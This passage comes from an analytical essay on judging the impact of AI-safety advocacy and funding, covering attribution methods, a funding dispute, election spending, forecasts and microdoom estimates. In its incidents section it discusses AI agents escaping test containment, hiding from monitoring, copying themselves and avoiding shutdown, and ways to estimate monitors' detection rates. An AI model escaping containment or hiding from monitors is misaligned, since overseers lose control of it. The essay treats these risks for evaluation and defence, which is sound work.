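A busy MP who had already decided on the rule might also paste in the group's text to save time, in which case the group supplied the wording but did not cause the rule. The evaluator also can't count the same trace twice. If the MP repeats the phrase in a speech, multiplying by 12 again would raise the estimate to 97 per cent, even though she was probably just reading out her own amendment.

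The 75 per cent estimate covers only the group's influence on the bill's text. Suppose the bill has a 0.5 chance of becoming law with the rule intact, the regulator then has a 0.5 chance of enforcing it, and a new auditor then has a 0.2 chance of getting a company to fix a flaw that the old auditor would have missed. The chance that the brief leads to such a fix is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 4 per cent, and the flaw might never have led to a theft.

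### Asking people who were in the room

The person who drafted a rule may remember where it came from, so interviewing insiders is often the quickest way to trace its origin. But most insiders have reasons to slant their answers. A politician may overstate the role of a group whose help she wants again, and her staff may credit her instead. According to a review by Animal Ask, a group that researches campaign strategy for animal advocates, lobbyists' ratings of their own success are higher than estimates based on objective data.

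An evaluator should first ask the drafter where the three-year rule came from and mention the group only later, because an unprompted answer is stronger evidence. Suppose the drafter would name the group unprompted with probability 0.5 if its brief was the cause and 0.1 if it wasn't. If she names it, the estimated probability that the brief was the cause rises from 20 to 56 per cent. If the evaluator asks outright whether the brief was useful, a polite drafter might agree with probability 0.9 if it was the cause and 0.6 if it wasn't, so her agreement raises the estimate only to 27 per cent. Opponents are worth interviewing too. A company lobbyist who complains that the group wrote the clause has little reason to flatter it, although he may exaggerate its influence to alarm his clients.

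Evaluators use a *bellwether interview* to look for a wider effect. They tell an influential person only the general subject, such as technology policy, and note whether she brings up AI audits herself. This can show that an issue has risen on the agenda, but not who was responsible.

### Starting from the change

*Outcome harvesting*, which Ricardo Wilson-Grau and colleagues developed, starts with changes that have already happened and works backwards, whereas contribution analysis starts with an activity and follows it forward. The evaluator first agrees with the evaluation's users on what they need to know. She then collects changes in what officials, companies or other groups do, and briefly describes who changed what, when, and how the organisation may have contributed. She goes over these descriptions with the organisation's staff, then asks independent people who know about each change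 whether its description is right. Finally, she interprets the confirmed changes and helps the users act on them.

This method suits a group whose plans changed during the year, because it can find results that nobody intended. A group that set out to influence Parliament may discover that its brief had more effect on an insurer, which now asks AI companies about their auditors.

An outcome harvest contains only changes, which is a weakness. If a group tried to influence 30 decisions and the evaluator confirms its part in four, a report on those four will make the group look successful. Work that stopped something from happening is also easy to miss, because a clause that a minister quietly dropped leaves no new text. An evaluator can reduce the first problem by listing decisions from the parliamentary record instead of asking the group for its highlights.

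### Is evaluating advocacy a science?

Funders disagree about how much such methods can do. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt call advocacy evaluation a form of "trained judgment". They compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who weighs official reports, friendly sources and known lies against each other and relies on contacts built over years. They think formal criteria mostly just make such judgments look objective.

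Teles and Schmitt are especially sceptical of interim goals. A plan might promise a win in one state, then a number of co-sponsors, then a national law. But a state victory can be a fluke, and an early win may mobilise opponents. A modest law can exhaust the campaign's supporters and convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem. A cause can also look hopeless for decades and then succeed quickly. Teles and Schmitt would rather ask whether an organisation notices changes in politics and adapts to them, and whether the people in its field listen to it. They admit that opinions about an organisation are hard to collect, because competitors may judge it too harshly and friends too kindly.

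The advice to judge a whole portfolio of grants works only if the portfolio is large. Suppose each of a good funder's grants has a 10 per cent chance of a major success, and each of a poor funder's has a 2 per cent chance. With ten independent grants each, the good funder has no major successes 35 per cent of the time, and the poor one 82 per cent, so a complete failure is only weak evidence of bad judgement. With 50 grants each, the figures are 0.5 per cent and 36 per cent, so a complete failure would be strong evidence. Few funders of AI advocacy have made 50 such grants, and their grants are far from independent, since one election can make them all fail. Evaluators of a portfolio also still need to estimate what would have happened without the grants, because a funder who backs 50 laws that would have passed anyway has a perfect record despite having no effect.

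Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King, writing for the Walton Family Foundation, replied with "Advocacy Isn't Soft" in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The foundation requires each advocacy group to state who will achieve what, by when, how much will change, and how anyone will know. Groups can amend these measures later. Their main example is the New Teacher Project, a non-profit whose 2009 report, "The Widget Effect", the foundation helped pay for. The report argued that American schools rated almost all teachers alike, and US education secretary Arne Duncan soon cited it in a speech. For a later report, which Duncan also cited, the foundation planned to track press coverage and then downloads.

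Anyone can check these observations, and the foundation was right to collect them. But a minister who already wants to change teacher evaluation will welcome a report that agrees with him, so his citation is better evidence that the report was useful than that it changed his mind.

Showing that a report influenced policy isn't enough to show that it improved the final outcome. Many states then reformed how they evaluate teachers. Matthew Kraft and Allison Gilmour looked at 24 of them in *Revisiting the Widget Effect* (2017) and found that in the vast majority, schools still rated fewer than 1 per cent of teachers unsatisfactory. Joshua Bleiberg and colleagues later used the staggered timing of the reforms to estimate their effect on pupils, and found average effects on achievement very close to zero. Walton's measures would have recorded a success throughout, because the report got attention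 and the policy it favoured spread, even though pupils' achievement barely changed.

A second reply came from Redstone Strategy Group, a consultancy, also in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Redstone scores a campaign from 1 to 5 on nine conditions:

- Three concern the agenda: a working legislature or other venue, events that create demand for the policy, and a feasible solution.
- Five concern adoption: a flexible plan, strong leaders, influential allies, public support, and champions among the decision-makers.
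- The last is whether some institution can and will carry out the policy.

Redstone averages the scores within each stage to estimate the chance of getting through it, then multiplies the chances for the stages that remain. The evaluator does this twice, with and without the campaign, and the difference is the campaign's contribution. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of adoption from 0.4 to 0.6, while the chances of reaching the agenda and of being implemented each stay at 0.5. The overall chance rises from 0.10 to 0.15. If the policy is worth $100 million and the campaign costs $1 million, the expected return is $5 for every dollar.

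The Hewlett Foundation used this method to choose states in which to support clean electricity. For Hewlett's first choice of state, Redstone estimated that a stronger renewable energy requirement had about a 90 per cent chance of passing with Hewlett's grants, and that the groups it would fund contributed 50 percentage points of that. The second number matters more, because grants that only raise the chance of success from 88 to 90 per cent are a poor use of money.

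Averaging the scores can overstate a bill's chances. If four of the adoption conditions are almost fully met but no decision-maker supports the bill, the average is still high, although the bill may have no chance. The scores are also guesses, often made by the person seeking the grant.

Redstone's best argument against relying on judgement comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that experts develop reliable intuition only where events are fairly regular and they get a lot of practice. A grant officer who sees two major AI laws pass in ten years has neither. But with so few cases, nobody can calibrate the formula on major laws either. The sensible compromise is for the officer to write down, before each grant, how likely she thinks various smaller results are with the grant and without it. After 40 grants, a funder can at least check whether results she called 70 per cent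 likely happened about 70 per cent of the time. This would test her forecasts of what happens with a grant, but not her guesses about what would have happened without it.

### Estimates of lobbying's effect

Animal Ask looked for a typical effect in research on lobbying and advises evaluators against using one as a starting point. A lobbying success rate combines the rate at which similar policies succeed anyway with the increase due to lobbying, and most studies measure only the total. Animal Ask found a single study that isolated the increase, and it covered one policy issue in one setting.

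Groups choose which bills to lobby on, which biases the total upwards. If they mostly lobby for bills that are already likely to pass, those bills will pass more often than others even if lobbying has no effect. Defending the status quo looks especially effective for the same reason. In a legislature where 90 per cent of bills fail, a lobbyist who opposes every bill but does nothing to stop them will get the outcome he wants 90 per cent of the time.

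Other biases lead studies to understate influence. Researchers concentrate on prominent fights in the US Congress, where each side cancels much of the other's effort, and any one group probably matters less than it would on an obscure clause in a state bill. Studies also tend to miss influence over what gets onto the agenda. Animal Ask reports that many studies, sometimes a majority, find no effect or one that differs from what theory predicts. Lobbying may still be useful, because a study can easily miss a small effect that is worth having. Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) estimated that spending on lobbying changed the chance of a US energy bill passing only very slightly, but that the average return was over 130 per cent because so much money was at stake.

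Experiments are possible for some steps. Daniel Bergan randomly chose which New Hampshire legislators would get emails from supporters of a workplace smoking bill, and found that the emails substantially increased voting support for the bill. For whole campaigns, Animal Ask suggests asking experts or panels of people with good forecasting records, which still relies on judgement, but judgement that can be scored.

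### The Center for AI Policy

A dispute about one small American organisation, the Center for AI Policy, involved all these difficulties. The center lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws, chiefly for compulsory outside audits of the most advanced models, with a government office that could block a release. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers and never had more than ten full-time staff. In May 2025 its director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that it would have to close within weeks unless donors provided more funding. It stopped most of its active operations that June for lack of money.

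In his appeal, Green-Lowe counted 406 meetings with congressional offices, 20 events and 46 appearances in mainstream media. He also listed results that are closer to policy:

| Claim | What it is evidence of | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Three offices accepted edits to their AI bills | Influence on the text of bills | Later versions of the bills keep the edits |
| Three offices quoted the centre in press releases on bills it had endorsed | Offices found its support useful | Co-sponsors say the endorsement affected their decision |
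| It was the only listed endorser of a bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA | Other groups had neglected the bill | The bill advances further than similar bills without endorsers |
| A congressman it had endorsed wrote to AI companies in language like that of its candidate survey | Possible influence on the letter | The language does not appear in earlier documents by others |

The edits are the best evidence here, because when an office accepts proposed wording, there is little doubt about where it came from. But Green-Lowe said that naming the offices would breach Washington's norms, so outsiders can't read the changes. None of the three bills passed. He blamed an unusually unproductive Congress, which is fair, so their failure is weak evidence about the centre's skill. Still, the edits have value only if a later law contains them.

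Green-Lowe also criticised how funders make decisions. Several had turned the centre down in 2025, after donors had supported it readily the year before, and he said none could offer a specific criticism of its work. Some said that other projects looked more promising, or that third parties had told them the centre was not a good use of money. He wanted funders to publish criteria with points for such things as the number and importance of edits to bills, endorsements in official press releases, favourable press mentions, and events that politicians attend. A funder could still overrule the total, but would have to explain why. He argued that without such criteria, a group cannot know what its donors expect, and donors cannot tell whether they are following their own principles or just backing people who resemble them.

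The funders answered briefly and mostly in private. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) told the centre that it respected the centre's policy work but doubted its political skill. It also said the centre's counterfactual impact fell short of the bar for groups that lobby, which it set especially high. Donations to such groups get worse tax treatment in the US, so money for them is scarcer. Others in the field thought cost-effectiveness was too hard to estimate precisely. Another worry was that groups scored on meetings would arrange hundreds of pointless ones with junior staff.

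Supporters of the criteria reply that a funder can score the quality of meetings too, and that food inspectors use checklists without making restaurants worse. The Los Angeles hygiene grades are less reassuring, since scores there clustered just above the cutoff for an A. But a private score that a funder can overrule creates a weaker incentive than a grade posted in a restaurant's window.

People close to the centre also acknowledged that it had caused some of its own problems. It had hired too quickly and put some people in unsuitable jobs, and two of its founding members left early after disagreements about direction. A funder could reasonably count these problems against it without being prejudiced against advocacy. When every large funder has declined to support a group, outsiders considering a donation can't easily tell whether the funders know something they would rather not publish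 or are copying each other.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Open Philanthropy's stated objection concerned counterfactual impact, which none of the proposed measures captures. If the centre cost $2 million over its life, it spent about $5,000 for each meeting or $670,000 for each edited bill. Neither figure is much use without knowing what another group would have achieved with the money. But a funder who says that a group's counterfactual impact is too low is making a quantitative claim, and Green-Lowe was entitled to ask how the funder reached it. Funders could settle part of the dispute by removing the names from the records of the centre and of three advocacy groups they did support, then asking former congressional staff to rank the four. If the centre came last, that would support the funders' judgement, even though they explained it poorly.

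### Work that leaves no trace

Some people who advise governments on AI argued in 2026 that the whole debate favours the wrong work, because the most effective influence is invisible. In a country like France, they say, three or four officials may matter more for AI policy than the legislature. An adviser gains these officials' trust by helping with whatever they are working on that month, and sends them private memos instead of publishing reports. The officials then call the adviser when a question about dangerous AI comes up. Advisers avoid publicity because it could end the relationship, so donors see only the groups that give interviews.

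This is plausible, because ministers do rely on people they trust, and an official who takes advice may not want to reveal its source. But an adviser whom everyone ignores would leave no public traces either. In process-tracing terms, the likelihood ratio is about 1, so the lack of traces should not change our estimate of the adviser's influence.

Secrecy also removes the usual ways of catching bad work, because outsiders can't criticise a private memo. An adviser who annoys the few officials who matter can make them unwilling to hear from other groups, without those groups finding out why. Advisers who need to stay on good terms with officials have a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects, such as the possibility that an AI system escapes human control. Counting how often official documents adopt an adviser's recommendations doesn't solve this, because officials most readily adopt recommendations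 that match what they already planned to say.

A funder can still check a confidential claim. The adviser could deposit every memo, successful or not, with a trusted third party on the day she sends it. Someone who follows the ministry but has not seen the memos could estimate how likely each recommendation was to appear in official policy within a year. If the estimates for 40 recommendations add up to 4 but 12 appear, the adviser probably had some influence, or at least knew the ministry's plans unusually well. Confidential interviews with one or two officials could help distinguish these explanations.

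### Election spending and win rates

Election spending has the opposite problem, because the results are public and easy to count. Leading the Future, the group with over $100 million to spend against strict AI rules, faces rivals that support candidates who favour safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to one of these rivals, Public First Action. Voters do not choose the new Congress until November, but such groups often advertise their candidates' win rate.

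The cryptocurrency industry set the pattern in 2024, when its main political group, Fairshake, and its affiliates spent more than $130 million. About nine in ten of the candidates they backed won, but this is weak evidence of influence. Well over nine in ten members of the House of Representatives who seek re-election usually win, so a group can get an excellent record by backing candidates who were already likely to win.

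Suppose two groups each back 20 candidates:

| | Backs safe candidates | Backs close races |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of winning without the money | 90% | 40% |
| Wins expected without the money | 18 | 8 |
| Actual wins | 19 | 11 |
| Win rate | 95% | 55% |
| Wins above expectation | 1 | 3 |

The second group has probably done more, although the first has the better win rate. Even the second group's result is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce 11 or more wins about 13 per cent of the time. An evaluator would need forecasts for each race made before the group announced its support, and would have to allow for anything the group knew that the forecasters didn't.

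The purpose of political spending may not be to win races. A donation to a candidate who is likely to win can bring gratitude or a meeting, and an attack on one politician can frighten others. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety who was running for Congress. The result of a race like his can't show whether the spending worked, because a candidate might lose a crowded primary for other reasons or gain from the publicity of being attacked, and legislators elsewhere might drop their AI bills in either case. A better measure would be whether legislators who face a difficult election sponsor fewer AI safety bills after such spending begins, compared with colleagues in safe seats.

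### Do funders favour what they can count?

If private advice is hard to verify and meetings are easy to count, funders may increasingly favour groups that hold a lot of meetings. Green-Lowe's published criteria and Walton's insistence on measurable outcomes could add to this tendency. Under the multitask model, groups that depend on grants would then neglect whatever their funders don't count.

The best evidence that this happens comes from foreign aid. Andrew Natsios, who ran the US Agency for International Development from 2001 to 2006, argued in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010) that pressure to report numbers pushed the agency towards delivering goods and services, which staff can count, and away from building institutions, which changes more but takes longer to show results. He saw this firsthand, though he was also defending his old agency against its auditors.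 Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) has broader data, on over 14,000 projects from nine aid agencies. He found that agencies that gave their field staff more freedom did better in unpredictable places than those that managed by targets from headquarters. His finding is more about the harm of managing by numbers than about which projects funders choose.

The evidence on whether AI safety funders favor work they can count is thin and mixed. Legislative advocacy gets a small share of the money, perhaps a few per cent, although the estimates are rough and many grants are private. Research, which produces papers and citations, gets far more. But tax rules, fear of a political backlash and grantmakers' backgrounds could also explain this gap. The Center for AI Policy also had plenty of numbers to report, including 406 meetings, but they helped it less than they should have if funders simply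 paid for what they could count.

For a few thousand dollars, a funder could test whether counts of meetings, downloads and press mentions bias its reviewers. It would write 30 pairs of grant applications, each pair describing the same work with and without the counts, and show each reviewer one randomly chosen version from each pair. The counts should be typical for a group of that size, so that they give no real information about its quality. If reviewers scored the versions with counts higher, the average difference would be roughly the number of points to deduct for this bias.

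## Estimating effects on a catastrophe that has not happened

A funder who waits for the final outcome to avoid the trouble with counting meetings may learn little, even after decades. Suppose a new law either halves the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, or does nothing. The probability of fifty years without a catastrophe is 0.995⁵⁰, or 77.8 per cent, if the law works, and 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 per cent, if it does not. Fifty such years are therefore only 1.29 times as likely if the law works, and someone who began with even odds should end up 56 per cent confident that it worked.

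Reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 595 years without a catastrophe, and even with an effective law the chance of lasting that long would be only 5 per cent. A catastrophe would not settle the question either, since one in the first year would favour the view that the law did nothing by only two to one. If it killed everyone, nobody would be left to do the calculation, so any evaluator will find no human extinction in the record, however high the risk was.

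The longer a record without a catastrophe, the more tightly it limits the plausible yearly risk. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) cites a calculation by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues based on the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the chance of surviving this long would be below one in a million, so the true risk from natural causes is almost certainly lower. ChatGPT is about four years old, and at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, four years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly risk above 53 per cent. The models have also changed so much that the first of those years is poor evidence about the risk in the next year.

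Evaluators therefore use substitutes for the final outcome. For each substitute, it matters whether anyone has checked it against reality and whether a plausible error in it would change what a funder pays for.

### Forecasts that depend on an earlier event

A *conditional forecast* is an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens first. If experts think a catastrophe is much less likely once a certain event has occurred, an evaluator can watch for that event, which may come decades before the catastrophe would.

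The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, tried to find the most informative events. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-term prediction questions. Each estimated the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate. Anyone whose idea became one of the best questions would get $1,000.

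The institute's staff turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and McCaslin and colleagues used these quick answers, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shorter list. The same superforecasters and 11 experts then answered questions from this list more carefully. At the start, the average estimate was 0.25 per cent among the superforecasters and 17 per cent among the experts.

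McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer should remove on average. A question about an event scores well if the event is reasonably likely and would change the person's estimate a lot. A score of 100 per cent would mean that the answer removed all of that uncertainty.

| Event | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|
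| By 2050 AI kills over a million people, which nobody intended, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030 AI systems keep large numbers of people from their money, voting, travel, the internet or housing | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050 developers have to shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070 no AI system is both highly capable and, by the available tests, aligned with what people want | 0.4% | 14.7% |

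These scores are low, but the questions due to resolve by 2030 were still, on average, nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions on public forecasting sites.

One person accounts for most of the superforecasters' score on the second event. This forecaster gave the event a 0.5 per cent chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened, for a score of 25 per cent. The other seven averaged about 0.5 per cent. The top question also ranks first because of one strong opinion.

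The last event would have made the experts more worried and the superforecasters slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned advanced AI as a sign that there would be no advanced AI at all. A campaign that prevented advanced AI from being aligned would not have made anyone safer.

The absence of a warning can also be informative. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, an earlier project by the institute, the people most concerned about AI said they would worry less if AI progressed for years without developing certain dangerous capabilities. The absence of those capabilities would be stronger evidence than the absence of a catastrophe because they expected the capabilities to appear much sooner.

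### Why causing the event may not lower the risk

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and there is a 25 per cent chance that every leading developer will pass an outside safety audit by 2030. The risk is 4 per cent if they all pass and 12 per cent otherwise. These numbers are consistent because 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 12 = 10. The audits would score about 2.4 per cent on the institute's scale, even though learning that every developer had passed would lower the estimated risk by more than half.

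Developers who pass an audit may simply be more careful, so a campaigner could be wrong to conclude that getting every developer through one would lower the risk by eight percentage points. If care explains the whole gap in risk between developers who pass and those who don't, putting a careless developer through an audit leaves the risk at 12 per cent.

Suppose a campaign raises the chance of universal audits from 25 to 35 per cent. If the audits cause the whole eight-point gap in risk, the campaign lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points. If they cause half of it, the reduction is 0.4 points, and if they are only a sign of safety and don't contribute to it, the reduction is zero. The forecasts fit all three cases equally well, but which one is true could by itself determine whether the campaign is worth funding.

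McCaslin and colleagues did not ask their interviewees whether the links were causal. An evaluator could ask each forecaster how likely a catastrophe is if they learn that every developer passed, and how likely it is if they learn that every developer passed only because of a donor's campaign. If the answers are 4 and 11 per cent, against a starting estimate of 12 per cent, the campaign gets credit for reducing the risk by one percentage point instead of eight. This estimate still relies on opinion, but the forecasters are judging the effect of the campaign itself.

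### The forecasters' record

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but people who made such forecasts have also answered questions about the near future. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 superforecasters and experts in a 2022 tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of their questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Their similar accuracy gives little reason to prefer either group's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, which was 0.38 per cent for the superforecasters and 3 per cent for the experts.

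Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress. For example, superforecasters gave roughly a 2 per cent chance, and experts roughly 9 per cent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from two companies did so in July 2025.

Conditional forecasts can mislead when people misjudge how soon the condition will be met. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most did not expect a model to do this until after 2030, but later tests indicated that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A funder who used the 0.3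 per cent figure because those abilities seemed years away could have underestimated the risk fivefold.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters predicted the result of the laboratory trial with novices more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. Forecasters also thought that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. It is reasonable to expect the risk of an outbreak to rise less than novices' success, because a person who can do the laboratory work still faces other obstacles.

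Long-run estimates can change greatly without any such test. In the conditional trees project, the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.25 per cent in July 2023 to 0.94 per cent in a follow-up survey in early 2024. Five of the seven who answered the second survey did not change their minds, but the other two roughly quadrupled their estimates. An evaluator who valued a project by multiplying the average by the project's effect would have found the project almost four times as valuable after the second survey.

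The first of the institute's questions close in 2030. Researchers can then see whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. That would be a useful test of consistency, but consistent forecasters could still be wrong about extinction. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public version of the exercise, stays open until 2100.

### Incidents and near misses

Small failures happen more often than disasters and sometimes have the same causes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and nearly hit the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

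NASA has collected confidential reports of such near misses since 1976, and people who report an unintentional mistake get some protection from penalties. Its staff use the reports to find hazards, but they warn against using the number of reports to estimate how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to measure how close each near miss came to disaster. Its analysts start with whatever failed at a plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, allowing damage to the reactor core. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The commission later estimated that the plant's condition had created about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage.

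This method gives more weight to serious near misses. Ten events that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage add up to 0.001 expected accidents, while a single event with a 1 in 100 chance adds 0.01. A plant operator who prevented the single event would have prevented ten times as many expected accidents as one who prevented the other ten. The calculation is possible because engineers know how a reactor's parts depend on each other and have long records of how often pumps and valves fail.

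The AI incidents disclosed in 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are useful mainly as proof that certain failures can happen. They show that leading developers could not reliably confine their models during tests. They also justify paying for better containment, since an evaluator can check whether a new barrier would have stopped the agents involved.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. To do a calculation like the nuclear commission's, an evaluator would need to know how likely an escaped agent is to copy itself, avoid shutdown and cause enormous harm. Engineers have no failure records for those steps. Even to calculate a simple incident rate, an evaluator would need to know how many comparable tests ended without an incident and what share of escapes the companies' monitoring detects.

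Changes in detection can reverse the apparent trend. Suppose a law requires AI companies to improve their monitoring and report every escape from a test environment:

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 million | 2 million |
| Actual escapes | 100 | 60 |
| Share detected and reported | 20% | 70% |
| Reported escapes | 20 | 42 |

Reports more than double, even though escapes fall by 40 per cent and escapes per run by 70 per cent. A funder who judged the law by the number of reports would stop supporting it just as it was starting to work. A funder could also mistake a drop in reports for success, because companies that expect a costly pause after every incident have a reason to look less carefully.

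Evaluators could estimate the detection rate by planting harmless escapes without telling the monitoring team. If the team catches 14 of 20, the detection rate is about 70 per cent, and 42 reports suggest about 60 real escapes. With only 20 planted escapes, the number of real escapes could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 90. Real escapes may also be harder to notice than planted ones, particularly if an agent tries to hide.

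### Risk averted per career or grant

Some people skip the intermediate steps and estimate how much a career or grant lowers the chance of catastrophe. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures this in *microdooms*, each a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe. Its simplest model assumes that 350 people work on AI safety, that the ideal number is 100,000, and that a field of that size would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. The benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so each new person helps less than the one before.

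With n people now, an ideal size of N and a maximum reduction of R, this formula gives the published result for one more career:

risk averted = R × [ln(n + 2) − ln(n + 1)] / ln(N + 1)

For the figures above, this is 0.2 × 0.002845 / 11.51 = 0.000049, or 49 microdooms. The formula's main input is R, which nobody has measured. The table changes the inputs one at a time and keeps each change in the rows below it:

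| Assumption | Microdooms averted by one career |
|---|---|
| Published version | 49 |
| 1,100 people already work in the field, as Hazem assumes | 16 |
| The ideal field would halve a risk of 0.38 per cent | 0.15 |
| Someone else would have done 70 per cent of the work | 0.045 |

The last figure is about 1,100 times smaller than the first, even though none of the new inputs is extreme. The 0.38 per cent is the superforecasters' estimate from the 2022 tournament, and the 70 per cent follows from Hazem's own assumption about replaceability.

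*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* also gives two other models. One assumes that the existing 350 people lower the risk by 10 points in total and that a tenth of them account for 90 per cent of that reduction. The average person then averts 286 microdooms (10 points divided by 350), but the median person averts 31. The other assumes that growing from 350 to 10,000 people would lower the risk by another 10 points, or about 10 microdooms for each added person. It concludes that in every model a career averts at least one microdoom. But every model assumes a reduction of 10 or 20 points, so their agreement is weak evidence.

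Whether this range matters depends on the decision. At 8,000 present-day lives per microdoom and $5,000 to save a life through a good global health charity, 49 microdooms are worth about $2 billion and 0.045 are worth $1.8 million. If a research career costs donors $2 million, it is about 1,000 times as cost-effective as the global health charity at the top of the range and slightly less cost-effective at the bottom. The range matters less to a donor choosing between two similar AI research grants, because the unknown R multiplies the value of both and cancels out of the comparison.

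Hazem, a university student deciding on a career, used a more detailed model to estimate that a new AI safety researcher would do as much good as someone donating $5.1 million a year to the charities that GiveWell recommends. The model assumes that each doubling of the total amount of safety research done lowers the risk by 5 per cent of its current level. Hazem says that nobody has measured this number, and he drew on a range that a commenter suggested on an online forum.

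Hazem had also assumed a 0.75 per cent chance of AI catastrophe, which he attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. Almost six weeks later, a member of the group pointed out that its published estimate was 25 per cent. Hazem acknowledged the mistake, said he had probably failed to check a number that an AI model found for him, and warned that other inputs might be wrong too. Because the result is roughly proportional to the risk, the correct figure would have raised it from $5.1 million to about $170 million a year. Nothing about the original result looked wrong enough to reveal this 33-fold error. Correcting it would not have changed his decision, because he was very unlikely to donate even the smaller amount.

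A much smaller error about whether safety research raises or lowers the risk could change the decision. One commenter objected that the model left out the possibility that the research does harm, for instance by making AI easier to sell. Hazem suggested a 90 per cent chance that research lowers the risk and a 10 per cent chance that it increases the risk by the same amount, which would cut his estimate by a fifth. At 50/50 the estimate would be zero, however large the risk of catastrophe.

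In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025), a public discussion of such estimates, one researcher replied that anyone making them has to make up important inputs, and that changing those inputs would radically change the results. He still thought more people should attempt them. Another suggested stating what a grant would achieve under a particular set of assumptions. This seems sensible, because donors who put the risk at 0.4 per cent and at 20 per cent could then use the same evaluation with their own numbers.

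For some broad decisions, a rough estimate of the risk is good enough. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), the economist Charles Jones points out that US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than US yearly output per head, about $86,000. If the risk is only 0.1 per cent, removing it is still worth $10,000 per person. This is a good argument for spending much more on reducing the risk if useful projects exist, but it doesn't show which projects are useful.

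### Simulating policies with language models

A policymaker could also use a language model to simulate each policy's effects. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, 2026) tested a way to do this for three harms from AI in the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. They began with short stories about each harm, set about five years in the future. Members of the public had suggested remedies, such as requiring publishers to disclose their use of AI.

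For each set of remedies, a model rewrote the stories as if those remedies were in force. A model then rated how severe the harm was and how many people it affected, before and after the change. The overall score was:

score = α × (reduction in harm) − β × (cost) + γ × (public preference)

The weights α, β and γ represent how much the policymaker cares about each part. Barnett and colleagues assigned the cost ratings themselves and took public preferences from earlier surveys. The 31 possible remedies for political manipulation form over two billion combinations, so the researchers searched by repeatedly combining and altering the best sets found so far.

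The weights strongly affected the recommendations. The search chose only one or two remedies when all three parts counted equally, but between 7 and 15 when only harm mattered, including some that the researchers considered illegal or technically impossible. One remedy for political manipulation, making technology companies disclose how they collect and use data, appeared in 69 per cent of the final sets. Its selection was therefore less sensitive to the weights, but the same mistaken rating could have put it in all of those sets.

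Barnett and colleagues checked the model's ratings against those of 109 US residents for 18 stories. The correlations were 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. These are respectable results, especially since people in an earlier dataset barely agreed with each other (average reliability was 0.07). But they show only that the model can predict how bad a story seems to the public. Barnett and colleagues say they measure perceived reductions in harm, and they intend the method as a way to choose policies for further study.

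The simulation also leaves out the intermediary, because each rewritten story assumes the remedy is already in force. A remedy that scores well could be a poor use of a campaign's money if it has almost no chance of becoming law.

In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) use language models for a more modest purpose. They score how strongly a proposal emphasises goals such as national security or civil rights, and say explicitly that they do not assess whether it would work. They warn that scores from commercial models vary with the model and the wording of the request. An evaluator can at least check a score for emphasis by reading the proposal.

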